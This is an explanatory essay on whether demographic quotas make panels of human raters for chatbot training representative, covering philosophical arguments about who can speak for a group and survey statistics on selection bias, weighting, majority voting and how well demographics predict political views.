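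Salkin defends her account by saying that it describes a power audiences already have, without approving of every use of it. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Salkin explains how Meera's answer can affect Jains even though none of them chose her, and Townsend and Lupin explain why Jains have still not had their say. At most, Meera speaks *as* a Jain, from within the group, since speaking *for* Jains would mean that her words counted as theirs.

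Treating one person's opinions as the group's can also silence that person. Townsend and Lupin describe an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, given the pseudonym Jay, who kept telling his colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. They went on treating his opinions as the Indigenous perspective, and he resorted to keeping a blank face. A rater who felt the same way might choose the neutral option, which the developer would record as indifference.

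### Who gets into the room

Even if a developer tries to find out whether its raters know their group well, the circumstances that put those people within its reach may also make them unusual members of the group. In a 2020 essay for *The Philosopher*, Táíwò recalls a freelance journalist who offered to hand him a story about an experience neither of them had had, because he is Black and she didn't think she was the right person to write it. His parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into advanced classes and then university. This background made his life unlike the lives in the story, but it also made him likely to be offered it. He writes that if he had grown up in the kind of poor community she had in mind, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

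Táíwò accepts that social position affects what people know, and that marginalised people have an advantage in learning some things. He objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. Schools, immigration rules and prisons have already filtered who is present, so this deference tends to produce what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

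A quota for Jains will still be filled by people who, like Meera, have internet access, spare time and a good command of the language of the task. If these Jains are more relaxed about outsiders' jokes than other Jains are, the developer will hear from the more relaxed members and may mistake their views for the whole group's.

Táíwò himself gives the best reply to his argument, which is that deferring to someone from the group is often an improvement on what came before, and that person may well know more than anyone else present. Meera is more likely than most raters to notice if a joke misdescribes her religion. A defender of quotas could add that his criticism applies more to deferring to a few individuals than to counting the answers of many. A developer could recruit two hundred Jains, set quotas for income and education among them, and defer to none of them individually. That would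 weaken the filter, though the sample would still miss people who never do rating work.

He proposes organising around a result instead. After the city of Flint, Michigan, changed its water source in 2014, residents complained of discoloured, bad-smelling water, while the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was Black, as were many of the residents, but this did not protect them. Residents handed out sample kits and worked with scientists whose laboratories could show that the agency's report was fraudulent. A developer can't simply copy this, because no laboratory can test whether a joke is offensive. But it could invite Jain organisations to submit the chatbot answers that trouble their members, so that the developer would not be the only one choosing what gets judged.

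### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Not every rater needs standing. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which differ in the reason they give a developer to act on a rating.

In the **extension** role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with, so they should choose raters who judge as they would and drop those who diverge too much. The instructions should ask something like which answer best fits company policy. Designers can check the ratings against their own answers, known as gold-standard labels, or measure how often raters agree with one another. A majority vote is usually enough to combine the ratings, since disagreement is mostly noise. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and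 they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when selecting raters.

Demographic sampling is pointless here, and Coyne would expect the pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. The one exception is when the designers want to follow the community's judgment. They should then choose and instruct raters as they would to gather evidence about the community.

In the **evidence** role, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. If that is a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, the developer should select raters for knowledge, ask them to use it, and treat agreement as a good sign. A majority vote can work well here, because if each rater is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one rater. Demographic sampling adds little to a question about doses. It can help with questions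 about harm, since people in different social positions may notice different harms, but this requires a wide range of people, not the population's exact proportions.

The evidence may instead concern what a community believes or prefers. Coyne puts offensiveness in this category, arguing that the community's standards settle what is offensive. The developer then needs either a pool of raters that mirrors the community or people who are unusually good at judging its views. The developer should not reward agreement or use gold-standard labels, because members of real communities disagree. It should also keep the percentages. If 30% of Jains would find the ants joke offensive, a majority vote would reduce that finding to "no". Demographic sampling is the usual way to measure a community's views, but it is useful only to the extent that the panel reproduces them, so a developer with a more accurate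 method would have no reason to keep the quotas.

In the **authority** role, raters give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right. A patient who refuses an operation gives the surgeon a reason to stop, even though the refusal is no evidence that the operation would fail. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 American election. Who won is a factual question, but Coyne thinks the public is owed a say in whether the chatbot answers it.

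Raters with authority should be a random and representative selection of the public. The instructions should tell them what their answers will decide, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce a given output. Gold-standard labels are inappropriate because they would let the designers mark the public's decisions as errors. Tests of agreement are also inappropriate. Majority rule is the natural starting point for combining votes, although Coyne says fairness may call for something else, such as extra weight for a minority whose preferences differ sharply from the majority's. Of the three roles, only this one requires a representative panel, because the panel's authority is supposed to come partly from being representative.

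Some combinations of roles are self-defeating, such as treating raters as the public's representatives while dismissing those who disagree with the designers. Raters can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

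### Whether a panel can acquire authority

No group authorises a rater panel, and the company that convenes it pays its members and writes its questions. Coyne still thinks that a panel, unlike a lone rater, may acquire some authority if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents to be bound by it. Coyne draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lottery to support the first condition. On the company's control, Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them.

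The comparison with agencies shows only that a company can give away power it already has. Two firms in a dispute can give an arbitrator authority over them by agreeing to accept the ruling, but that doesn't entitle the arbitrator to speak for the public. Likewise, a developer can bind itself to follow its panel on jokes about religion. This would give the panel authority over the developer, but it could not entitle the panel to speak for Jains, because the developer never had that right to give.

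Random selection might give a panel some standing with the wider public. If everyone has the same chance of being drawn, people who dislike the result can at least see that the organisers did not choose the members. A panel that fills its quotas with volunteers lacks this assurance, even if its final shares match the census, because people who never saw the advertisement had no chance of selection. Even a true lottery would not make Meera the delegate of the Jains, because any authority belongs to the panel as a whole, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature".

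*Public Conception of Political Authority* sets a demanding test. It holds that a legitimate authority acts "in our name", so that its rules count as ours and we are responsible for them. If the ants joke caused an outcry, it would be absurd to tell Jains that they were partly to blame because Meera had approved it, and almost as absurd to tell the public that it was to blame because a panel had approved it.

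It is easier to check whether the company has bound itself. The company would have to announce in advance which questions the panel decides, publish the answers and follow even the ones it dislikes. If it can discard them, the panel is only giving advice. Coyne admits that companies seldom consent explicitly, and one example given of the authority role shows how much control they can keep. In jury learning, a 2022 method, the developer decides which groups' judgments determine a classifier's output and in what proportions, whereas a court would not let one party choose the jury.

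Claiming authority the panel lacks can do harm. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that outsiders made the decisions while it keeps much of the control, so that the outsiders seem to be to blame for a bad answer. Coyne accepts that there can be good reasons for a company to keep the decision, including its interest in how its product talks and the public's interest in having someone to hold responsible. But a company that keeps the decision should not describe its raters as the people's representatives.

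### What Meera's answer means

The developer could ask Meera for her own view of the joke or for the view she thinks Jains hold. The wording of the question, as well as her role, affects what the developer can learn from her answer.

| Role | "Do you find this joke offensive?" | "Would most Jains find this joke offensive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Beside the point, unless her taste matches the designers' | Useful if company policy is to avoid what most Jains would find offensive |
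| Evidence of a fact, such as whether the joke does harm | One person's reaction, which may reveal a harm others missed | Testimony about other people's reactions, as good as her knowledge of them |
| Evidence of Jains' preferences | One response in a poll of Jains | One informant's estimate of the poll's result |
| Authority | A reaction, but not yet a vote on what the chatbot may say | A prediction about other people, which is not a vote either |

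Asking raters whether they are offended can give a very different result from asking whether most of their group would be, even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose a hundred Jains perfectly represent the group's opinions, and thirty of them find a joke offensive. Asked for their own view, 30% will say they are offended. Asked whether most Jains would be offended, all hundred will say no if they know roughly what other Jains think. The second result is 0%, which leaves out the minority's view. Asking each rater to estimate the percentage of Jains who would be offended would avoid this if their estimates were good.

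Asking for the group's view also changes who should answer. The developer now needs someone who knows what Jains think, whether or not that person is a Jain. A scholar of the religion or a volunteer who talks to families at a temple every week might do better than Meera. Asking Meera for the group's view also openly makes the demand that Salkin warns about. If she agrees to answer on behalf of Jains, she meets Townsend and Lupin's condition that a spokesperson must intend to speak for the group, but she still lacks the group's authorisation.

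If Meera is in the authority role, the developer should ask her whether the chatbot ought to tell such jokes. Asking her to answer "as a representative of the community" raises an old question about elected politicians, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as whether they should act as delegates or trustees. A delegate follows constituents' wishes, while a trustee does what he or she judges best. Meera can't act as a delegate because she has no way to find out what other Jains want. As a trustee, she could vote against the joke even though it made her laugh, because she thinks a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't tell it.

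The developer also has to decide whose standards count. On a panel that matches a country's demographics, Meera may be the only Jain among a thousand raters, so the joke will probably pass whatever Jains think of it. If only Jains' standards count, her answer is the only relevant one.

Many instructions don't tell raters which standard to judge by. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its raters in 2022 to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to judge by company policy, their own values or the community's. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, because each rater answers a different question. If Meera and another Jain both mark the ants joke as inoffensive, the developer will record that they agree, even though she may mean that it made her laugh, and he may mean that it upset him but that he doubts other Jains would mind.

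## What quotas can and cannot correct: the statistics

A developer usually wants a number from a panel, such as the share of the public who would approve of an answer. A demographic quota can correct the panel's average even if, as critics often object, a person's sex, age or education is a poor guide to that person's opinions. This is possible because correcting an average and predicting an individual's opinions depend on different quantities.

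### Weak predictors and biased averages

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a joke about a religion, and a developer wants to know what share of people approve of the refusal. Half the population has a university degree. The refusal is approved of by 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates, so the rate for the whole population is 50%.

Statisticians measure disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, a group in which a share p approves has a variance of p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits a population's disagreement into two parts:

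Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

Y is a person's answer and G is the person's group. The first term is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the group averages. The between-group share is the second term divided by the total variance.

In the example, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average lies 0.1 from the population's, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total. Guessing that graduates approve and non-graduates don't would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

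Education therefore explains very little of the disagreement. But if 80% of the rater pool are graduates, the pool's approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, six points too high. A quota that makes half the panel graduates brings the rate back to 50%, although a degree still predicts an individual rater's opinion poorly.

The error is the excess of graduates in the pool (30 points) times the gap between the groups (20 points), or six points. It is proportional to the gap, so when there is no gap, a quota has nothing to correct. The between-group share of the variance is the square of the gap when the groups are the same size and the population is evenly split on the question, which makes moderate gaps look negligible. A 10-point gap explains only 1% of the variance but still moves this pool's average by three points. The size of the gaps on real political and moral questions has to be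 measured with surveys.

A simulation by Eckman and colleagues extends the example to trained classifiers. They shifted two types of rater's chances of calling a tweet offensive by 5 to 30 percentage points in opposite directions, then trained classifiers on balanced, skewed and reweighted labels. With skewed labels, the predicted probabilities differed from the true share of people who would be offended, and the error grew as the gap between the two types widened. Reweighting corrected this error. The accuracy of the yes-or-no verdicts barely differed between the pools, as one would expect if a shift of a few points changes a verdict only when opinion is nearly even. For hate speech, a much rarer label, reweighting helped only on tweets that divided raters. However, the few type B raters in the simulated pool were a fair sample of their type, which real volunteers may not be.

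### When volunteers differ from their group

Now suppose that 55% of the non-graduates who volunteer for rating work approve of the refusal, while the rate among all non-graduates is still 40%. The skewed pool gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 55% = 59%. With the quota, the result is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 55% = 57.5%. The true figure is still 50%, so the quota removes 1.5 of the 9 points of error. The remaining 7.5-point error is larger than the skewed pool's error in the first version of the example, even though the panel now has the right share of graduates.

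A quota can even increase the error, because it gives more influence to the unusual volunteers. If 70% of them approved, the skewed pool would show 62% approval and the balanced panel 65%. Weighting would have the same effect because the arithmetic is identical. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) cites a comparison by Steven Gittelman and colleagues in which 12 of 17 online samples had larger errors after weighting than before.

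A quota controls how many people are sampled from certain groups, called cells, such as graduates, or graduate women if the quota combines traits. For the quota to work, the people in each cell who take part must answer, on average, like those who don't. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) calls this condition "missing at random within cells". If it holds, weighting each cell to its population share gives an unbiased estimate for the population. *kpop* (Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz, 2021) starts from a stricter condition, that answers and participation are statistically independent among people with the same traits.

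A quota, as Mercer notes, guarantees only that the sample matches the population on the traits it covers. It can't guarantee that the raters from each group are typical of that group, which has to hold separately for each question. *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence on Probability and Nonprobability* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2020) concludes that no general theory explains when nonrandom samples will be accurate, so their validity depends on the topic and the survey. Non-graduate raters might be typical of non-graduates when they judge recipes but not when they judge jokes about religion. A developer who uses the same pool for thousands of prompts therefore can't assume that a pool that is accurate on one topic will be accurate on another.

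Quotas fail most directly when the opinion itself affects who takes part, as with the cyclist who signs up to label parking violations. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that adjusting for known traits may not fix this.

### Quotas checked against official figures

Survey researchers can measure how badly the condition fails when the true answer is on record. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, bought three samples of online volunteers, each with more than 10,000 people, and had the vendors fill the same demographic quotas. On 24 questions with answers known from federal surveys, the samples were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points. They then tried seven weighting methods, and none brought the average error below 6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter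 registration and evangelical identity to the demographic weights removed 1.4 points more error than demographics alone. More elaborate statistical methods never removed more than 0.3 points beyond what the simplest method did.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reports that using demographic weights to control for region, sex and age also barely reduced the bias in a Korean simulation of election polls.

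In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) compared three volunteer samples with three panels recruited from random postal addresses. They weighted all six the same way, and the volunteer samples also had quotas for age by gender, for race and ethnicity, and for education. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the volunteer samples and 2.6 for the random panels. The volunteer samples' average error was much larger within some of the quota groups, at 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults.

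Many of these respondents were probably neither young nor Hispanic. Only 0.1% of American adults had received three or more of four government benefits in the previous year, but 6% to 9% of the volunteers claimed to have, as did 16% to 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. Pew Research Center suspects that some people give whatever answers seem likely to qualify them for a paid survey, including false answers about their age and ethnicity. A quota for a scarce group of raters could make this worse by giving people a reason to claim they belong to it.

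These studies mostly tested facts such as employment and health, so the size of the errors may not carry over to values. Random recruitment doesn't remove every bias either, since all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Pollsters could discover these errors, but no official record shows how many people approve of a chatbot's refusal, so a developer who fills every quota usually can't tell how much error remains.

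### Single traits and combinations

Marginal quotas can leave a panel with the wrong mix of cells even if the volunteers in every cell are typical. In the table below, the population and the panel are both half women and half graduates, but the panel has too few graduate women and too few men without degrees. The last two columns show two invented patterns of approval.

| | Share of population | Share of panel | Approval, pattern 1 | Approval, pattern 2 |
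|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 25% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Women without a degree | 25% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Men with a degree | 25% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Men without a degree | 25% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| **True population rate** | | | 50% | 50% |
| **Panel's rate** | | | 50% | 44% |

In pattern 1, being a woman and having a degree each add 20 points to approval, regardless of the other trait. Marginal quotas are enough here because the panel's surplus in some cells cancels its shortage in others. In pattern 2, only graduate women differ from everyone else, and the panel's approval figure is six points too low even though it meets both quotas. The weighting method called raking, which adjusts one trait at a time and repeats until they all match the population, has the same weakness.

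Something like pattern 2 happened in the 2016 American presidential election. Many state polls, especially in the Upper Midwest, had the wrong candidate ahead. According to Hartman and colleagues, some pollsters did not weight by education, and many who did still had too few white Midwesterners with little education because they had not accounted for the combination of region, race and education. A late swing among undecided voters also contributed to the errors.

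Crossed quotas, which set a target for every combination of traits, would solve this, but the number of cells soon exceeds the number of raters. Six traits with three values each make 3⁶ = 729 cells. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) uses this count to explain why the organisers of such assemblies can't represent every combination. A developer who wanted ten raters in each cell would need 7,290 people, some with very rare combinations of traits.

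Survey researchers face the same problem when they weight responses. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to match a 2016 poll of 2,062 people to the electorate on eight characteristics, including party. These characteristics produced 12,347 possible combinations, or cells. The cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population, and weighting cannot make up for the empty ones. Finer cells make it more plausible that respondents resemble the nonrespondents in their cell, but they leave fewer respondents for estimating each cell's answer. As a compromise, the researchers match single traits exactly and combinations approximately, giving priority to the simpler combinations. A developer could do something similar by setting quotas for combinations of only the two or three traits most likely to interact on the subject in question.

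### How many raters a group needs

A panel can be large enough to estimate the population's average but too small to describe any one group within it. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. For a random sample of n people from a group in which a share p approves, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows the standard error for the approval rate among non-graduates, 40% of whom approve, and for the 20-point gap between them and graduates when the panel has equal numbers of both.

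| Raters in each group | Standard error, non-graduates | Range that would contain about 95% of estimates | Standard error, gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 10% to 70% | 21.9 points |
| 30 | 8.9 points | 22% to 58% | 12.6 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30% to 50% | 6.9 points |

With ten raters in each group, the standard error of the gap is larger than the gap itself, so the panel's results could easily show non-graduates approving more than graduates do. With a hundred in each group, that is very unlikely. The formula uses the number of people, so ten raters who each judge a thousand answers still count as ten.

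Weighting also reduces precision. If a pool of 100 raters has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, each non-graduate must count four times as much as each graduate for the two groups to have equal influence. A standard formula by the statistician Leslie Kish divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. The result here is 64, which means the weighted pool is about as precise as 64 equally weighted raters. A quota that recruits 50 from each group is therefore preferable if the developer can fill it with equally typical people.

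More raters reduce chance error but don't correct the bias that arises when volunteers differ from the rest of their group. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large sample can mislead. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated by 17 percentage points the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccination. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from random addresses, was off by 4.2 points.

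The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau weighted by education, race, age and sex within states, and its weighted sample closely matched the population on education and race.

Bradley and colleagues trace these errors with an exact formula for an unweighted average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and whether the survey records them. With 250,000 responses from 250 million adults and an even split of answers, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of about 16 points. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

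### How majority votes can undo a balanced panel

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and exactly 10% of a developer's panel, and the group's panelists are typical of it. Three randomly chosen panelists rate each answer, and the majority decides. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) calls this method commonplace. As calculated earlier, 73% of answers then have no rater from the group, 24% have exactly one, and only 2.8% have two or three.

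If everyone in the group finds an answer harmful and nobody else does, the group casts 10% of the votes but wins 2.8% of the time. As the number of raters per item increases, the group is more likely to be represented but less likely to win. With five raters per item, the group is absent from 59% of items and has a majority on fewer than 1%. With fifteen, it is absent from 21% and has a majority on about three items in 100,000. In practice, other raters are often divided, so a single rater from the group may decide the result.

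Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority, with five labels per item. As the two groups disagreed on more items, majority vote and four more sophisticated methods recovered the minority's view less often, because they treated disagreement as error. The researchers' method, which estimates a separate label for each group, did much better, but it needed enough minority raters on each item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the method needed more than fifteen. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise making sure that each group covers enough items instead of just collecting more labels. But they assume that everyone in a group shares one correct answer. Non-graduates who split 60 to 40 have no shared answer, and a single label for the group would hide the views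 of two fifths of them.

In real datasets too, majority labels leave out the views of many raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that 27 of 82 raters had very low agreement with the majority label when judging whether texts expressed disgust, though some of them may have been careless. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. But majority voting overrides any minority, including people who share an unpopular opinion but no demographic trait.

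A developer could reserve one of the three places on every item for the 10% group, but the group would then cast a third of the votes, and the other two raters could still outvote its rater. Replacing the vote with a weighted average deals with both problems. The group's rater counts for 0.1 and each of the others for 0.45, and the developer keeps the resulting proportion instead of turning it into a yes or no. Over many items, these averages reflect the population if the raters are typical of their groups, but on any single item one person's answer represents the whole group.

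## How well demographics predict political and moral views

A quota on race or education removes more error when the groups differ more in their opinions. The longest record of such differences is in voting. Surveys have asked Americans about every presidential election for more than seventy years, and commentators routinely explain the results by how Black, Latino, young or college-educated people voted. If demographic traits predict any opinion well, they should predict votes well.

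### Guessing a vote from a census form

Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, measured how often a model can correctly predict a person's vote from demographic traits alone. They used data from the American National Election Studies, a national survey series, for the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. For each election, they fitted a model to 80% of the respondents who said they had voted for the Democrat or the Republican, then used it to predict the votes of the other 20%. They tested it on separate respondents because a model can fit its own sample well by picking up chance patterns in the data.

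Kim and Zilinsky used age, gender, race, education and income to predict how people voted. Their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can pick up combinations of traits, such as older white men without degrees, predicted 63.9% of votes correctly, averaged over all the elections. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did about as well, at 64.5%. The random forest's accuracy rose to 67.4% when they added religion, church attendance, region, marital status, work status, home ownership and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the country.

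A coin toss is too low a baseline because some elections were lopsided. Guessing that every voter chose Richard Nixon in 1972, for example, would have been right about 62% of the time. Across the 18 elections, always guessing the party that got more votes would have been right about 54% of the time on average, based on the official two-party results. The five traits improve on that by roughly ten percentage points and the longer list by roughly thirteen, though the survey respondents' votes differ a little from the official results.

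When Kim and Zilinsky added party identification, meaning whether people consider themselves Democrats or Republicans and how strongly, to their demographic model, its accuracy in predicting votes rose to at least 90% in most elections since 1996. Kim put the average for the whole period at about 87% in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Is Demographic and Geographic Polarization Overstated?* (2021). Adding people's positions on issues raised accuracy by only another half a point. Party identification is nearly the same thing as the vote, and some people may adopt a party because they like its candidate, though Kim thinks that is rare. Even so, the result rules out erratic voting as the explanation for the demographic model's limited accuracy.

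Predictions from demographics did not become more accurate over the decades, although Kim and Zilinsky had expected them to as the parties drew apart. One reason may be that trends offset each other. Between 2012 and 2020, education divided voters more, while race divided them somewhat less.

### Groups that change their votes

Forecasters have often assumed that groups will keep voting as they do now. Kevin Phillips predicted a lasting Republican majority on this basis in 1969, and John Judis and Ruy Teixeira predicted a Democratic one in 2002. The method multiplies each group's expected share of the electorate by its current support for a party, and adds up the results:

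V = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … 

The forecaster updates each group's share of voters (n) but does not change the share of that group voting Republican (p).

Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, tested how well demographics predict votes, using US elections from 1952 to 2020. They fitted a model of voting in one election and used it to predict later ones from voters' age, gender, race, income, education and type of area. The forecasts used the exact demographic makeup of the later electorate, which a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance. They still did about as badly as assuming that the next result would repeat the last one, and their typical error was 22.1% larger than that from predicting a 50-50 split every time.

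The same model did fit votes in its own year modestly well, so demographics are still somewhat informative. It failed as a forecast partly because the makeup of the electorate changes slowly, which left little change to predict, and partly because the groups' support for the parties shifted. The parties also changed their platforms, sometimes in response to the same demographic trends. Calvo and colleagues found that groups' stated positions on policy issues shifted even more than their votes did.

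The last two American elections show how fast a demographic group's votes can shift. Donald Trump's share of the Black vote rose from 8% in 2020 to 15% in 2024, and his share of the Hispanic vote rose from 36% to 48%, according to a Pew Research Center study described by ABC 17 News. By 2026, much of this shift had reversed. The Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about a quarter of Black men who voted in 2024 chose Trump, but only about one in ten voted for a Republican in the 2026 House elections. Voters under 30 split roughly evenly in 2024, but about seven in ten voted Democratic in 2026.

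Some of these swings probably reflect changes in who voted. Pew attributed the changes between 2020 and 2024 largely to turnout, since relatively few people switched sides. Midterm elections also draw fewer voters than presidential ones, and people vote for local candidates instead of choosing between the same two presidential candidates. A group's average vote can therefore change a lot while most of its members keep the same views.

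Raters on a balanced panel give their current opinions, so the panel does not depend on a group's views staying the same. But developers may use the preference data for years. If they collected judgments on political prompts from young people in 2024, those judgments might describe young people poorly by 2026, and reweighting the old answers to match the new census would not help.

*Polarized About Not By Race and Gender* (Reny, Geiger and Donovan, 2025) argues that the gaps in voting between races and between men and women have changed little in recent decades, while Americans' views *about* race and gender now divide the parties more than ever. A 2026 conference paper, *Have the US Partisans Become More Predictable?*, offers similar evidence. It used about 185 survey variables, including attitudes and tastes, to predict whether people were Democrats or Republicans. On a scale where 0.5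 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions' score rose from 0.692 in 1988 to 0.915 in 2024.

### Groups that mostly agree

Black Americans are the strongest case for using a demographic trait to predict political choice. In *The Geography of Racially Polarized Voting*, Kuriwaki, Ansolabehere and colleagues (2023) estimated how each racial group voted in all 435 congressional districts in 2016. Their survey had only 64 usable respondents in a typical district, so they used a statistical model to combine the answers of 28,462 confirmed voters, then adjusted the estimates to match the census and the election results.

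In the 2016 two-party vote, Trump won 59% of white voters, 29% of Hispanic voters and 7% of Black voters nationally. Guessing that a Black voter chose Hillary Clinton would therefore have been right 93% of the time. Black voters were united almost everywhere, with more than 85% backing the same party in 400 districts, compared with 35 districts for Hispanic voters and 13 for white voters. More than 80% of white voters in the Deep South chose Trump, but most white voters in parts of urban California and New York opposed him.

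Voting the same way shows agreement on only one choice between two options. Two Black voters may both vote against the Republican candidate and still disagree about abortion, policing or how a chatbot should talk about religion. Kim and Zilinsky mention a complaint that the Democratic Party neglects issues that matter to Black voters because it can rely on their support. If that is right, a group can vote almost unanimously for a party despite a good deal of dissatisfaction with it, and the vote alone would not show what the dissatisfied voters want.

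Religion predicts how people vote much better for some groups than for others. In 2026, white evangelicals voted Republican by 82% to 16% (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*). Their margin moved by only four points in a year when many groups swung by more than fifteen. Jewish voters favoured Democrats by 68% to 31%. Catholics split 50% to 49%, so knowing that someone was Catholic was little help in predicting their vote. The evangelical figure should be read with some care, since people usually call themselves evangelical partly because of their beliefs.

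A demographic trait may matter most when the group's own interests are at stake, but elections are a crude test of this because each vote reflects views on dozens of issues. In 2016, some Democratic commentators spoke of betrayal when a majority of white women voted against the first woman nominated for president by a major party. They assumed that white women shared an interest and saw it the same way. Ten years later, white women with degrees favoured Democrats by 29 points, while those without degrees favoured Republicans by 16, a gap of 45 points. The gap between white women and white men without degrees was much smaller, at 12 points. Sex might divide people much more sharply on a single question, such as one about maternity leave, so a developer would have to check its effect question by question.

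### Why a large gap can predict so little

In 2016, 59% of white voters and 22% of all other voters chose Trump. This 37-point gap is very large by the standards of opinion research, but it can look large or small depending on the statistic used to describe it. Every row of the table except the last follows from those two percentages and the approximately correct assumption that three quarters of voters were white. The last row is a finding by Kuriwaki and colleagues, who used four racial groups.

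| Measure | What it means | Result for race in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Difference between the groups' averages | 37 points |
| Accuracy | How often the best guess from race is right | 64%, against 50% without knowing race |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | How often a random Trump voter gets a higher predicted chance of voting for him than a random Clinton voter, counting ties as half | 0.64, where chance is 0.5 |
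| R-squared | Share of the variance among individuals that race accounts for | 10% |
| Reduction in typical error | How much closer predictions come to the votes than the overall average does | 5% |
| Share of variance among group averages | How much of the variation between racial groups in different districts comes from national differences between races | 60% |

The 10% and the 60% are compatible because the 60% describes group averages rather than individuals. Kuriwaki and colleagues compared averages such as the Trump vote among white people in one district and among Black people in another. Averaging removes the disagreement within each group, which accounts for most of the variation among individuals. About 41% of white voters opposed Trump, for example, but a comparison of averages leaves out their disagreement with other white voters. Quoting the 60% as if it described individuals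 would be an ecological fallacy.

Calvo and colleagues found a similar effect. The models they fitted to county averages implied much stronger links between demographics and voting than models fitted to individuals, and forecast large changes that did not happen. Counties with many graduates may vote differently for reasons that have little to do with the graduates themselves.

Accuracy can also hide a real difference between groups. In 2026, women under 30 favoured Democrats by 57 points and men under 30 by 35. The best guess for both is "Democrat", so knowing a young voter's sex doesn't improve the guess. A small R-squared would reflect the difference. Kim and Zilinsky found a similar pattern over time. Their demographic model's accuracy stayed flat, but its AUC rose by about 0.002 a year, or roughly 0.13 between 1952 and 2020. So demographics became better at ranking people from more to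 less likely to vote Republican, without changing many of the best guesses.

The choice of traits and model also matters. Calvo and colleagues' basic model reduced the typical error in fitting individual votes by 6.9% compared with using the overall average for everyone, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 13%. When they added traits such as occupation, religious attendance and whether a person's parents were born abroad, and used a random forest to find combinations, the reduction was 18%, an R-squared of about a third. This is more than Kim and Zilinsky's 67.4% accuracy would suggest, and it is the best evidence here that a detailed demographic profile can reveal quite a lot about a person's politics. However, no developer sets quotas for a dozen interacting traits at once.

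As with the graduates and non-graduates earlier, a larger gap between groups means a quota can correct more of the error in a panel's average, and 37 points is a large gap. Accuracy and R-squared measure how well one rater's answer can represent a group, and those results are much less encouraging.

### Moral values

Raters usually compare answers to moral questions rather than choose between political candidates. For example, a user might ask whether to report a brother who has been stealing from his employer. Suppose two raters are both 45-year-old women with degrees and similar incomes. One thinks the same rules apply to everybody and prefers the answer that advises reporting him. The other thinks family comes first and prefers an answer that helps the user talk to him. They would fill in a demographic form identically, but they weigh impartiality and family loyalty differently.

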